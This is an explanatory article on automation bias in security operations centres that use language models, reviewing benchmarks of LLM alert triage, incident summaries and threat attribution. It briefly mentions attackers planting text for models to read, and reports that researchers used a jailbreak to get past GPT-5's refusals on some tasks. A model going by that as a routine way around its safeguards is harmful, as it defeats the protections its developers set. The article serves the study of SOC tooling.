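# Automation bias and adversarial manipulation in security operations centres that use language models

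## Alert triage and the language model's place in it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts work through alerts, which detection tools raise when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Triage means deciding whether an alert is harmless, needs investigation or must go to someone more senior. Since 2023 many analysts have used large language models for part of this work. Some ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar command, while others receive a finished judgment on whether an alert is an attack. The models sometimes make mistakes, either on their own or because an attacker has planted text for them to read. A wrong output does little harm if the analyst notices it, but analysts may miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's output instead of checking the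 evidence oneself. Psychologists first studied this bias among pilots.

### From detection rule to closed ticket

For example, a laptop in an accounts department might start PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool, with a long encoded command. Attackers encode commands to hide what the commands do, so a rule in the laptop's security software would match the activity and raise an alert. Many investigations begin this way. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the yearly survey by the training company SANS Institute, reports what practitioners said triggers a response from their team. Alerts from endpoint security software, like the laptop's, came first at 86%. Automated alerts from the SIEM (security information and event management, the system that collects and searches an organisation's logs) followed at 78%, and reports from users at 77%.

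*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) describes what analysts typically do next. They quickly check whether the alert is relevant, look for related signals, search for context, and then decide from the evidence whether to escalate. Here the analyst, probably a junior one, first decodes the command, which fetches a script from a server inside the company and installs a printer driver. A search of the SIEM shows that the same command ran on forty other laptops that morning. The logs alone don't show whether this is a software rollout or a spreading attack. So the analyst looks up the account that ran the command in the staff directory, the server in the inventory of company machines, and the script's hash (a fingerprint of its contents) in a threat intelligence service, which collects information about attackers and the traces they leave. The IT department's change calendar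 lists a printer replacement for that day. All of this is consistent with a rollout, so the analyst closes the ticket as a false positive, meaning harmless activity that a tool flagged as an attack.

The ticket is a short record of the rule, the machine and user, the decoded command, what each search returned, the verdict and a sentence or two of reasons. The analyst may add a request to exempt the script from the rule. If the server had been outside the company, or the calendar had been empty, the analyst would have sent the same notes to a senior analyst and proposed disconnecting the laptop from the network.

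All this takes time that SOCs mostly do not have. Respondents to Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* said that a thorough investigation took about 75 minutes on average (the median was nearer 45), after an average wait of 55 minutes for someone to pick the alert up. They left roughly 28% of alerts uninvestigated, and 60% said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved material. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by Dropzone AI, a competitor, in which 55% of alerts were never investigated or validated. Both companies sell software that investigates alerts, and their figures differ twofold on nearly the same question, which suggests that nobody has a firm count. Still, many alerts would realistically go uninvestigated if a language model did not assess them.

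### Why most alerts are harmless

Detection rules are broad on purpose. A missed intrusion can do far more harm than a half hour wasted on a false alarm, and attackers use the same tools as administrators, so a rule narrow enough to ignore all routine administration would also miss some attacks. Coding assistants have recently added to the false alarms. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that these assistants open command shells, read stored credentials and set up network tunnels as legitimate work, which detection software cannot distinguish from the early stages of an intrusion. In the article's dataset of 16.9 million alerts from enterprise SOCs, AI tools had set off about 73,000. The article classes 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as genuine exposures short of an attack, and 0.02%, or about fifteen alerts, as real attacks. These proportions describe one unusual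 and fast-growing kind of alert and may not apply to others. For emails that staff report as suspicious, Microsoft puts the share of false positives at over 90% in most organisations.

The share of alerts that are real attacks is the base rate. When it is low, even an accurate tool gives odd-looking results. Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive, 10 of them real attacks, and a model judges them all. It catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts:

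| | Real attack | Harmless activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's verdict: malicious | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Model's verdict: harmless | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of real attacks that the model catches, is 90%. Precision, the share of its "malicious" verdicts that are right, is 9 out of 109, or about 8%. An analyst who works through the malicious verdicts will find eleven of every twelve wrong. An analyst who rechecks the harmless verdicts will agree with 9,890 of them and find a single false negative, a real attack that the model judged harmless. (Overall accuracy is about 99%, for what that's worth. A model that called everything harmless would score 99.9%.)

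Checking a "harmless" verdict takes several minutes and, day after day, changes nothing. The analyst probably becomes less attentive and starts to expect "harmless" before opening the alert, which is correct for almost every alert.

### Copilots, agents and auto-closing

A language model can be used at nearly any step of the printer case. It can decode the command, write the SIEM search, gather the lookups or draft the ticket. Its output may be a verdict (malicious, harmless or uncertain), a summary of what happened, an attribution (the name of the group or state behind an attack) or a recommended action, such as isolating the laptop. Some of this work is much easier to check than the rest. An analyst can run a decoded command through a second tool in a minute. To find what a summary leaves out, the analyst has to go back to the logs, which is the work the summary was meant to save. An attribution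 often rests on evidence from outside the organisation.

In an October 2025 note reprinted by the vendor Sangfor, the research firm Gartner listed triage, investigation, case summaries and response advice among the uses of "AI SOC agents", and said that some products carry out the response themselves. It warned that these agents are prone to hallucination and that most of their claimed benefits were unproven.

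Products differ in how much of the work they leave to the analyst. With a copilot, the analyst opens the alert, chooses what to ask and gets back part of the information needed to assess it. An agent works through a series of steps on its own to gather evidence and reach a verdict, so the analyst starts from a conclusion. With auto-closing, the model closes alerts it classifies as harmless, and no analyst sees them.

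Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent analyses the alerts created when staff report suspicious emails, and auto-closes those it classifies as false alarms. If it classifies an email as malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Microsoft has since expanded it into the Security Alert Triage Agent, which also covers identity and cloud alerts. The agent records its reasons and evidence for every verdict, but analysts have little occasion to read its reasons for closing an alert that has left the queue. In the example above, auto-closing would spare the analysts 9,891 alerts and leave them 109, including 100 false alarms, all of which they could correct. The one missed attack would be among the closed alerts, and nobody would find it unless someone sampled them. Dropzone AI, which itself sells agents, describes the false negative as the worst-case failure in *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner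 Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026).

Vendors and analysts use "assistant" and "agent" loosely. According to Dropzone AI, Gartner calls a feature inside an existing product an assistant and reserves "agent" for stand-alone software that works across many tools. By that definition, Microsoft's product would seem to be an assistant, even though it closes alerts without step-by-step human input. Who catches an error depends more on whether a person or the software takes the steps than on how many products the software connects to.

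### Who uses these tools, and for what

By mid-2026 most SOCs used AI of some sort. Crowley found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools: 36% said their SOC had made them a defined part of its operations, and 43% used them outside any defined workflow. The most common approach, at 38%, was to use a vendor's product as supplied. Machine learning includes many tools older than language models, so at most 79% used language models. A separate SANS survey, on AI in security generally, found that 78% of organisations used AI, up from 50% a year earlier. *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that trust in AI decisions had become the most common barrier to integration.

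Estimates of agent use differ widely. Gartner's June 2026 estimate, again according to Dropzone AI, was a market penetration of 1% to 5%, against 20% to 50% for assistants. In November, Kelly reported from Dropzone AI's own survey that 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations. Growth may explain some of the gap, but more of it probably comes from who answered and what they took "autonomous" to mean. Gartner's range looks like the safer guide to how many SOCs run a stand-alone agent, though neither figure gives the share that let software close alerts. Answers also differ by role. Zorz (2026), in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*, describes a survey by the vendor Swimlane of 500 security staff, all at organisations that already used AI. Three-quarters of leaders described it as extensively deployed, against about half of practitioners.

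*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how practitioners use the tools, based on 892 posts written on Reddit security forums between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 325 posts that mentioned a use, 43% concerned triage and incident response, 27% scripts and search queries, and 26% reports and documentation. When posters described tools they had adopted, they focused more on lower-risk work that they could check themselves. Only five posts described full automation, one of them from a security chief whose system isolates machines and disables accounts on its own. Another poster's team let a model assess high-volume, low-impact alerts and sent only the outliers to a person. The posters' roles are unverified, and Reddit users are probably keener on new tools than their colleagues.

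Speed is a large part of the appeal. One senior analyst in Nath and colleagues' sample said that a model had cut the average time to triage an alert from around 45 minutes to under two. That analyst's team does not let the model take actions and described its policy as "trust but verify", though two minutes leaves little time to verify the model's output.

Singh and colleagues provide the closest record of daily use. They analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' systems, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts were volunteers who used the model through a browser. It had no access to the internet or to eSentire's security systems, and company policy barred the analysts from pasting in confidential data. When the researchers sorted the queries by task, 31% were about commands, typically what a given command does; 22% were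 requests for help writing or tidying text; and 11% concerned code and scripts. Conversations were brief, and three-quarters of those with more than one query had only two or three. One analyst sent about 600 queries and 34 were light users, but the main tasks ranked in the same order when the researchers excluded the heaviest users.

Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. This is plausible, but the queries support it less strongly than they appear to. The model could not see the logs, so it was a poor source of verdicts whatever analysts preferred. Analysts who asked what a command does may also have received a judgment without requesting one, since the researchers noticed that answers often inferred the intent behind a command and pointed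 out suspicious behaviour. The researchers did not code the answers systematically and had no data on the model's accuracy or on the decisions that followed, so it is unknown how many wrong explanations ended up in tickets. Interviews with practitioners, such as those by Thurner and colleagues, are a better way to learn what analysts do with a model's drafts. The setting is also dated, because analysts in 2023 had to query the model themselves, while triage agents now give verdicts without being asked.

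### Two rates behind an unchallenged error

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the model wrongly labels the printer script malware and the analyst cuts forty laptops off from the network. An error of omission is missing a problem that the aid did not flag. For example, the script might really be malware that contacts a server abroad, but the model's summary does not mention the server, and the analyst closes the ticket without opening the logs that would have shown it.

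An unchallenged error is a wrong model output that the analyst adopts without correcting it, whatever the cause. Automation bias is one possible cause, but an analyst may also accept a wrong summary because nobody collected the evidence against it, or because even a competent analyst could not have spotted the mistake in the time available.

How many such errors occur depends on two rates:

unchallenged errors = outputs × (share of outputs that are wrong) × (share of wrong outputs that the analyst accepts)

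If a model produces 1,000 verdicts, 5% are wrong and analysts accept 60% of the wrong ones, 30 errors pass. Halving either rate reduces that to 15. The rate at which analysts accept wrong verdicts is easy to confuse with their overall rate of agreement, which is simpler to measure but much less informative. Analysts who agree with 95% of this model's verdicts might be rejecting exactly the 50 wrong ones, or accepting all 50 and rejecting 50 correct ones. If the system automatically closes alerts that the model judges harmless, the acceptance rate for those verdicts is 100% unless someone reviews the closed alerts.

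The model's error rate and the rate at which analysts accept its wrong verdicts are linked. Zorz points out that an analyst who rarely has to check the model's reasoning gets less practice at spotting when it is wrong. If a better model cuts the error rate from 5% to 2% but acceptance of wrong verdicts climbs from 60% to 90%, analysts accept 18 wrong verdicts per 1,000 alerts, compared with 12 at the old acceptance rate. An attacker who can write into the evidence also raises the error rate on the alerts that their own intrusion sets off, so an average over ordinary alerts does not predict the error rate on those.

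Muncaster (2026), in *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development*, reports that 92% of respondents to the Swimlane survey were confident they could identify an incorrect or incomplete recommendation. Yet over-reliance on AI was their top concern about expanding its use. Their confidence doesn't measure how often analysts catch wrong outputs. Measuring that requires knowing which outputs were wrong and observing what the analysts did with them.

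## Mistakes the model makes when nobody is attacking it

Several teams have a language model investigate the replayed logs of a staged intrusion. Every malicious event in the logs is labelled, so the teams can tell which of the model's outputs are wrong. Most of these tests include no text planted to mislead the model, so they measure how often it errs when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

### Where an investigation can go wrong

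A model that investigates the printer alert writes a search, gets records back, interprets them, settles on a verdict and writes the ticket. Each step has its typical error:

| Step | Typical error | Example in the printer case | How it looks to the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The search is invalid or too narrow | The model searches for the command on one laptop only | An error message, or a normal search |
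| Retrieve | The search finds nothing, and the model takes that as a sign of safety | It searches the wrong hour and finds no contact with a server abroad | "No suspicious connections" |
| Interpret | The model lacks local knowledge | It has no access to the change calendar, so forty identical commands look like a spreading attack | A plausible account of an attack |
| Conclude | The verdict is firmer than the evidence allows | It closes the alert after one search | A confident verdict |
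| Write up | The ticket contains an invented detail or leaves out a real one | It omits the server's address | A clear, fluent ticket |

A better model may still lack local knowledge, because training doesn't cover an individual company's change calendar. *REFINE* (2026), which proposes a way to keep triage agents up to date, attributes their failures to this lack of knowledge. Triage depends on which machines a company cares about, how it has handled similar alerts and how much risk its analysts tolerate. These change quickly, so fixed instructions become outdated.

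### How GPT-4.1 missed two attacks in five

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) followed the first four steps through 6,235 complete investigations. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 came from an attack, mostly scans of a web server, and 1,022 came from ordinary activity. The model, GPT-4.1, received one alert at a time. It could search for related alerts, follow a username or network address through the logs, count alerts over time and look for spikes before it had to dismiss or escalate the alert. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026.

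The researchers ran the model in five ways. In the simplest, Direct-Prompt, the model made up to three searches and gave a verdict. ReAct allowed up to five searches and let each result guide the next search. Self-Consistency ran three ReAct investigations and took the majority verdict. In Self-Refine, the model criticised and revised its own decision. In Chain-of-Verification, it wrote questions to check its decision, answered them and decided again.

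All five methods missed many attacks. Direct-Prompt did best, but it still dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, a false-negative rate of 40.4%. Self-Consistency dismissed 54.2%. Chain-of-Verification dismissed 70.2%, even though it processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.744 for Direct-Prompt and 0.371 for Chain-of-Verification.

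The model could recognise most of these attacks under some conditions, since at least one of the five approaches escalated 199 of the 225. Some of the variation between approaches is probably chance, because each investigated each alert only once, but much of it followed from what the searches returned. When ReAct's searches found no records, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts. When at least one search found something, it dismissed 30.3%. For Direct-Prompt the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. The two performed similarly on the 120 attack alerts where both found records, with Direct-Prompt escalating 85 and ReAct 79, but ReAct's searches found nothing more often.

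An empty search rules out only what the model searched for. If the model searches for a web address that the attacker visited once, it will find nothing beyond the original alert, whatever else the attacker did that day. None of the five approaches checked whether the model had searched widely enough. ReAct's escalation rate on attack alerts fell steadily as empty results accumulated, from 86.5% with no empty searches to 11.9% after two. This is a correlation, and some attacks may be harder both to search for and to recognise. Across all five approaches, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations that found no records. In the other 391, the model found records and still dismissed the alert.

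The habit is hard to notice because it usually gives the right answer. Investigations that found nothing led to 937 correct dismissals and those 211 wrong ones, so about 82% of these dismissals were right. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in this benchmark. If they made up one in a thousand, as in the earlier example, dismissing an alert because the investigation found nothing would be right nearly every time.

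The model did not investigate alerts more thoroughly before dismissing them than before escalating them, even though nobody may look at a dismissed alert again. The number of searches before dismissal and before escalation differed by at most 25%, and four of the five approaches had found fewer records when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated one.

### Why a second look added errors

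Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but turned 79 right ones into errors, lowering its F1 score from 0.665 to 0.550. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but turned 132 right ones into errors, and its F1 score fell from 0.669 to 0.371.

Tsegai and colleagues attribute this to the shared context. The reviewing model reads its own earlier reasoning along with the evidence and seldom goes back to the logs. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, it had no new records, so the review mostly reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

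The two reviews went wrong in different ways. Self-Refine mainly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into dismissals and 78 dismissals into escalations. The attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67, and its false alarms also rose. Shared context alone doesn't explain this difference, and the wording of the review may matter as much. A model told to criticise its decision may look for reasons to escalate, while a model that answers a list of checking questions may come to doubt a verdict of either kind. The researchers did not test the same review instructions with and without the earlier reasoning, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

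### How AIDA reduced missed attacks to 3.1%

The same team then built AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides the work among four components. The Strategist, a language model, decides what to look for. The Executor, software without a language model, runs the searches and writes each outcome to a ledger that no component can overwrite. The ledger distinguishes searches that found records, ran but found nothing, or failed. After at most five searches, the Strategist must give a final verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it.

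The Adversary works from a separate context and sees the Strategist's verdict and the evidence, but not the reasoning behind the verdict. It looks for contradictions, or for missing evidence that could change the answer. The Judge weighs the verdict against the challenge, then decides or sends the case back for another round, up to three in all. It can escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of malicious activity, and can dismiss one only with positive evidence of a harmless cause or after a search thorough enough to justify closing it.

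In one case, a user's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist proposed an attack verdict with 95% confidence, because the logins were too close together for a person to have made them. The Adversary objected that the ledger held no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace. The Judge dismissed the alert, which was harmless.

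With GPT-4.1 again as the model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and its F1 score was 0.958. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier approaches. An investigation took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The drop in missed attacks seems to come from the Strategist, not from the argument between the Adversary and the Judge. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, and each time it correctly stopped a false alarm. It never rescued an attack that the Strategist had dismissed, so the Strategist must have caught the same 218 attacks before the review began. The review then cut false alarms from 43 to 12. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist on its own caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system. When the Adversary had the final say in that test, it raised nine false alarms, against one for the full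 system, even though it worked in a separate context. A separate judge seems to help more than separate contexts do, at least against false alarms.

So the gain in recall came from how the Strategist searched and what its instructions contained. These instructions tell it to try other searches when the first come back empty. They also warn that, for scans, the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack. That advice fits the benchmark very closely, because two kinds of web-server scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and the researchers had tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. (Two detection rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the attack alerts and no harmless ones. A script that escalated those two rules and closed everything else would have beaten AIDA.)

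The comparison between approaches is valid despite this objection, because all of them were tested on the same alerts, but the 3.1% is a poor guide to what a working SOC would get. AIDA's seven misses included all three alerts for service scanning and one of the two for privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains administrator rights. Those numbers are too small to calculate a reliable rate, but missing an intruder with administrator rights is more serious than missing another web scan.

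The results from a second recorded attack are somewhat reassuring. Only 20 of the 337 alerts (5.9%) came from the attack, which included password cracking and data theft, and AIDA caught 19 of them with its instructions unchanged. It missed the other through the error described earlier. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared once in a long scan, got back only the original alert and proposed dismissal. The Adversary and the Judge agreed. They had the same incomplete evidence, so their independent review could not catch the mistake.

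Results also varied a lot between models. On the 300-alert test, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 with an F1 score of 0.952, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.717 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.098. False alarms would also make up a larger share of escalated alerts in practice than in testing. AIDA wrongly escalated 1.2% of harmless alerts. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts with 10 real attacks, that rate would produce about 117 false alarms alongside roughly 10 attacks caught, so only about 8% of escalated alerts would be real attacks.

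### Better scores when the evidence comes with the alert

Models look far more reliable when they don't have to find the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABENCH, which includes 135 network alerts for triage, each with a recording of the relevant traffic cut down to about 10,000 packets. On the first 100 alerts, half of them attacks, GPT-5 (2025) was right on 98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) on 96. Even GPT-4o-mini, a light model from 2024, caught 43 of the 50 attacks, a higher share than GPT-4.1 caught with any of the first five ALERT-BENCH approaches. The two benchmarks use different alerts, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the finding that models miss many attacks during retrieval.

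The other 35 alerts included only five attacks, and each of the four models tested caught four of them. Recall was therefore 80%, but with five cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 96%. GPT-5 raised no false alarms in either set, and GPT-4o-mini raised 34 in 80.

SIABENCH also contains 25 longer investigations with 229 questions, taken from platforms that train junior analysts. The model had to choose its own tools and examine memory dumps, malware, network traffic and phishing emails. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 81.7% of the questions in a case correctly, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 cases. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and got every question right in 5 cases. An early failure often caused later ones. For example, a model that could not extract a malicious PDF from the traffic could not answer any question about what the PDF did. GPT-5 also stopped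 some tasks because they appeared to violate its usage policy. The researchers got past this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, so a SOC that does not use one should expect some refusals.

The effect of workflow design is clearest where the model stays the same. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, gave four models an imagined alert that contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". In the simple version, each model also received an overview of the network alerts and had to give a verdict at once. In the workflow version, the model first chose from a few ready-made database searches, could write one of its own, and had to search the text logs for keywords. A second call to the same model summarised the results, and a third gave the verdict or asked for one more round. Each model ran 100 times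 on half an hour of logs from an attack, and 100 times on half an hour without one:

| Model | Attack logs, no workflow | Attack logs, with workflow | Harmless logs, with workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 uncertain | 100 malicious | 100 uncertain |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99 uncertain, 1 harmless | 94 malicious, 6 uncertain | 89 harmless, 10 uncertain, 1 malicious |
| Qwen3 30B | 65 uncertain, 35 harmless | 95 malicious, 2 uncertain, 3 harmless | 85 harmless, 14 uncertain, 1 malicious |
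| Gemma 3 27B | 100 harmless | 81 malicious, 15 uncertain, 4 harmless | 52 harmless, 48 uncertain |

Without the workflow, no model identified the attack in any of its 100 runs. The models answered "uncertain" in 264 of the 400 runs, which was fair because the overview left out the decisive evidence. These verdicts don't support Eilertsen and colleagues' description of the models as calling the attack benign, or the conclusion in Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* that a model without such structure "will guess". Only Gemma behaved as the article describes, and it called everything harmless, whether or not there was an attack.

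The decisive evidence was 286 failed logins for a single user in the login records. The workflow required a keyword search of those records and suggested words such as "failure", which gave the model a strong hint about where to look. The test also repeated a single attack, so the average of about 93% correct shows that the models behaved consistently on that attack but does not estimate how many different attacks they would catch. GPT-5-mini scored perfectly on the attack but returned an "uncertain" verdict in every harmless run, so it would not have reduced the number of alerts analysts had to review.

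### What summaries leave out and make up

In the Norwegian workflow, the model that gave the verdict read only the summary, so it missed anything the summary left out. People who read incident summaries are often in the same position. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied the last step of an investigation, in which someone writes up the findings for managers, auditors and lawyers. They worked with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. When the model wrote alone, 35% of its summaries left out critical details and 42% contained factual errors. Between 42% and 77% of the summaries had at least one of these faults, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

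Kramer and colleagues also let analysts write summaries with the model. This took the analysts less effort than writing alone, and the summaries became more readable and consistent. But a more readable summary is not necessarily more complete, and analysts may save effort by doing less to check the draft against the logs. The study appeared in August 2025, so its error rates are for older models.

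Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 suggest that newer agents still lose or add details in their reports. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on long, stealthy intrusions reconstructed from threat reports, with 16.4 million log records in all. It counted only attack actions for which the logs held enough evidence. On average, the agents' searches returned sufficient evidence for 44.3% of these actions, but the records cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. The reports therefore left out evidence that a reader would need to check more than two-fifths of the actions the agents had found.

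*LEGION* (2026), published in November, gives much higher scores for frontier agents. Across five agent designs and two simulated companies, reports contained 91% to 96% of the findings they should have. But only 61% to 72% of the indicators of compromise that the agents listed (the file hashes, domains and addresses that an attack leaves behind) were correct. If a SOC copies such a list straight into its blocking rules, a wrong entry can cut staff off from a legitimate service. *LEGION* includes adversarial noise in its logs, which probably makes the task harder than an ordinary investigation. Differences in scoring probably also explain part of the gap between its findings score and the 44.3% in *APTInvestBench*, since Wang and colleagues required specific records for every action.

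A summary may also name the wrong attacker, an error with causes of its own.

### Which errors a reader can see

Some failures are obvious to the analyst. A model that refuses, gives up, returns a database error or answers "uncertain" has at least shown that someone needs to look. A wrong answer in good prose gives no such warning. Jajodia and colleagues recorded these outcomes separately, as shares of all questions:

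| Model | Gave up or ran out of turns | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.2% | 19.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 7.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 4.4% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 6.8% | 11.5% |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, visible failures (refusals and dead ends) fell by more than four-fifths, while wrong answers fell by less than a quarter. An analyst who switched would see a large improvement, but about three-quarters of the remaining failures would be confident wrong answers, up from two-fifths. Between the two Claude models, by contrast, wrong answers halved and visible failures hardly changed. So newer models don't always have a larger share of hidden errors, but a drop in visible failures is a poor guide to how many wrong answers remain.

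Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, interviewed fifteen practitioners about what makes a good report. Their criteria include a clear and persuasive conclusion, concrete next steps, accurate facts with the assumptions stated, and proper use of local context, such as what a machine is for. Readers can judge the first two from the report alone, and language models tend to write clearly. But readers have to check the logs to judge accuracy and know the site to judge the use of context.

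Some of the model's mistakes are also harder to check than others. An analyst can search the SIEM for an invented domain and find within a minute that no machine contacted it, but if the model leaves out a domain, the analyst has nothing to search for. The analyst also has nothing to check when the model dismisses an alert because a search returned nothing, unless the ticket lists the searches and shows which ones came back empty. AIDA's ledger keeps that list, but Tsegai and colleagues leave open how analysts would use it and whether it would lead them to overrule a wrong verdict.

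## Wrong attributions in threat intelligence

Once analysts have attributed an attack to a group, they use the name to decide what to look for next. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang et al., 2025) gives the example of a healthcare network whose machines contact domains associated with the QakBot malware. If the team attributes this to a criminal group called TA577, the group's history suggests that the intruders will next install Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for controlling hacked machines, and finish with ransomware, so the team searches and patches accordingly. If the name is wrong, the team may spend the first hours of the response looking for the wrong things.

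### What analysts compare

If the script in the printer case had been malware and had contacted a server abroad, the analyst could have compared four kinds of evidence with past attacks. Analysts often check the first kind, the attacker's methods, against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that also lists which known groups have used each method.

| Evidence | Why it can identify a group | How it can mislead |
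|---|---|---|
| Tools and methods | A group may write its own malware or repeat an unusual series of steps | Many groups use the same public tools, and anyone can copy a published method |
| Infrastructure (servers, domains, addresses) | A server from an earlier attack turns up again | Groups rent from the same hosting companies and take over other people's servers |
| Timing | The activity fits one country's working day and holidays | Attackers can shift their hours and alter the timestamps in their files |
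| Targets | The victims suit one state's interests or one gang's business | Several groups want the same victims, and an attacker can add decoys |

A single clue is weak evidence, so analysts look for several that agree, preferably ones that are hard to fake. Malware whose source code has never leaked is better evidence than a tool anyone can download. The clues also have to be independent. Two groups that rent from the same host may share an address, so a second shared address from that host adds very little.

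A SOC usually sees only the attacks on its own organisation, so it depends on outside reports to compare them with attacks elsewhere. Those reports often disagree. One company gives more weight to shared servers and another to similarities in the malware, so they can assign the same intrusion to different groups.

### How a shared tool produces the wrong name

Meng and colleagues describe an attribution system that merged two separate campaigns, at least one of which exploited a 2022 flaw in F5 BIG-IP network devices. Both groups had used the same public attack script and, for a time, IP addresses from the same "bulletproof" host, a company that ignores complaints about its customers. The groups installed different malware and targeted different industries, but the system gave more weight to the similarities and attributed both campaigns to one group.

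A hypothetical example shows why the script was a weak clue. Suppose attackers hit these devices 1,000 times, and group A carries out 100 of the attacks and uses the public script in 80 of them. If the other attackers use the script in 360 of their 900 attacks, group A is behind 80 of the 440 attacks that involve it, or 18%. If the others use it in only 9 attacks, group A is behind 80 of 89, or 90%. Group A behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from how often other attackers use the script. A model that has read ten reports linking group A to the script has information about group A's habits, but analysts writing about group A have little reason to mention how often others use it.

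An old link can mislead a model in the same way. In 2023 the Cl0p ransomware group attacked users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. A model in the same study attributed the attack to a different gang, Silence, because of that gang's past link to Truebot, a program that downloads other malware. Later evidence pointed only to Cl0p. This error would have been harder to catch than one based on an invented link, because an analyst who looked up Truebot could well have found a genuine report that appeared to confirm the wrong answer.

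### Finding the name in a long report

The easiest form of attribution is to read a report whose author has already named the group. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on this task, using 350 reports on campaigns by 86 groups. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, while earlier tests had mostly used single sentences or paragraphs.

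GPT-4o named the right attacking group for 87% of the reports, and the other two models did so for 89%. When the models also had to give the campaign's start date, they got both right in 72% to 77% of cases. When they named the wrong group, the right name was usually in the report. Mezzi and colleagues think that irrelevant detail causes many of these errors. A report on one group often mentions others that have used the same methods, and a model can mistake a passing mention for the subject. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered accuracy to between 82% and 84%. Fine-tuning (further training on similar reports) lowered it to 68% for GPT-4o and Mistral.

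Mezzi and colleagues also call the models inconsistent and overconfident, but their evidence for this is weaker. They repeated each task ten times with the settings that allow the least randomness. With solved examples in the prompt, the interval around each model's score for group names had zero width to two decimal places, and the widest interval for any item the models extracted was two percentage points. These intervals are small, but they describe the overall score rather than the individual answers. A model could name the wrong group for forty reports on one run and for a different forty on the next without its score changing. The figures therefore don't show whether an analyst who asked again would get a different name.

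The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers, and compared this with how often it was right. The average gap was 16 percentage points for group names and 25 for campaigns. The two measures they used don't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. A model that is 97% sure of every campaign and right about 72% of the time would get the same two scores as one that is only 47% sure and right equally often. GPT-4o may well have been overconfident, but the study shows only that its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Analysts who accept every attribution above 90% confidence therefore can't count on fewer than 10% of them being wrong.

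### Working out the name from evidence

Meng and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model had to match the evidence to the most plausible of several candidate groups. They tested eight general models and seven specialised for security. GPT-5 chose correctly 89% of the time, Gemini 2.5 82% and Claude Sonnet 4 65%. The specialised models ranged from 41% to 77%, so training on security text did not make up for a weaker model.

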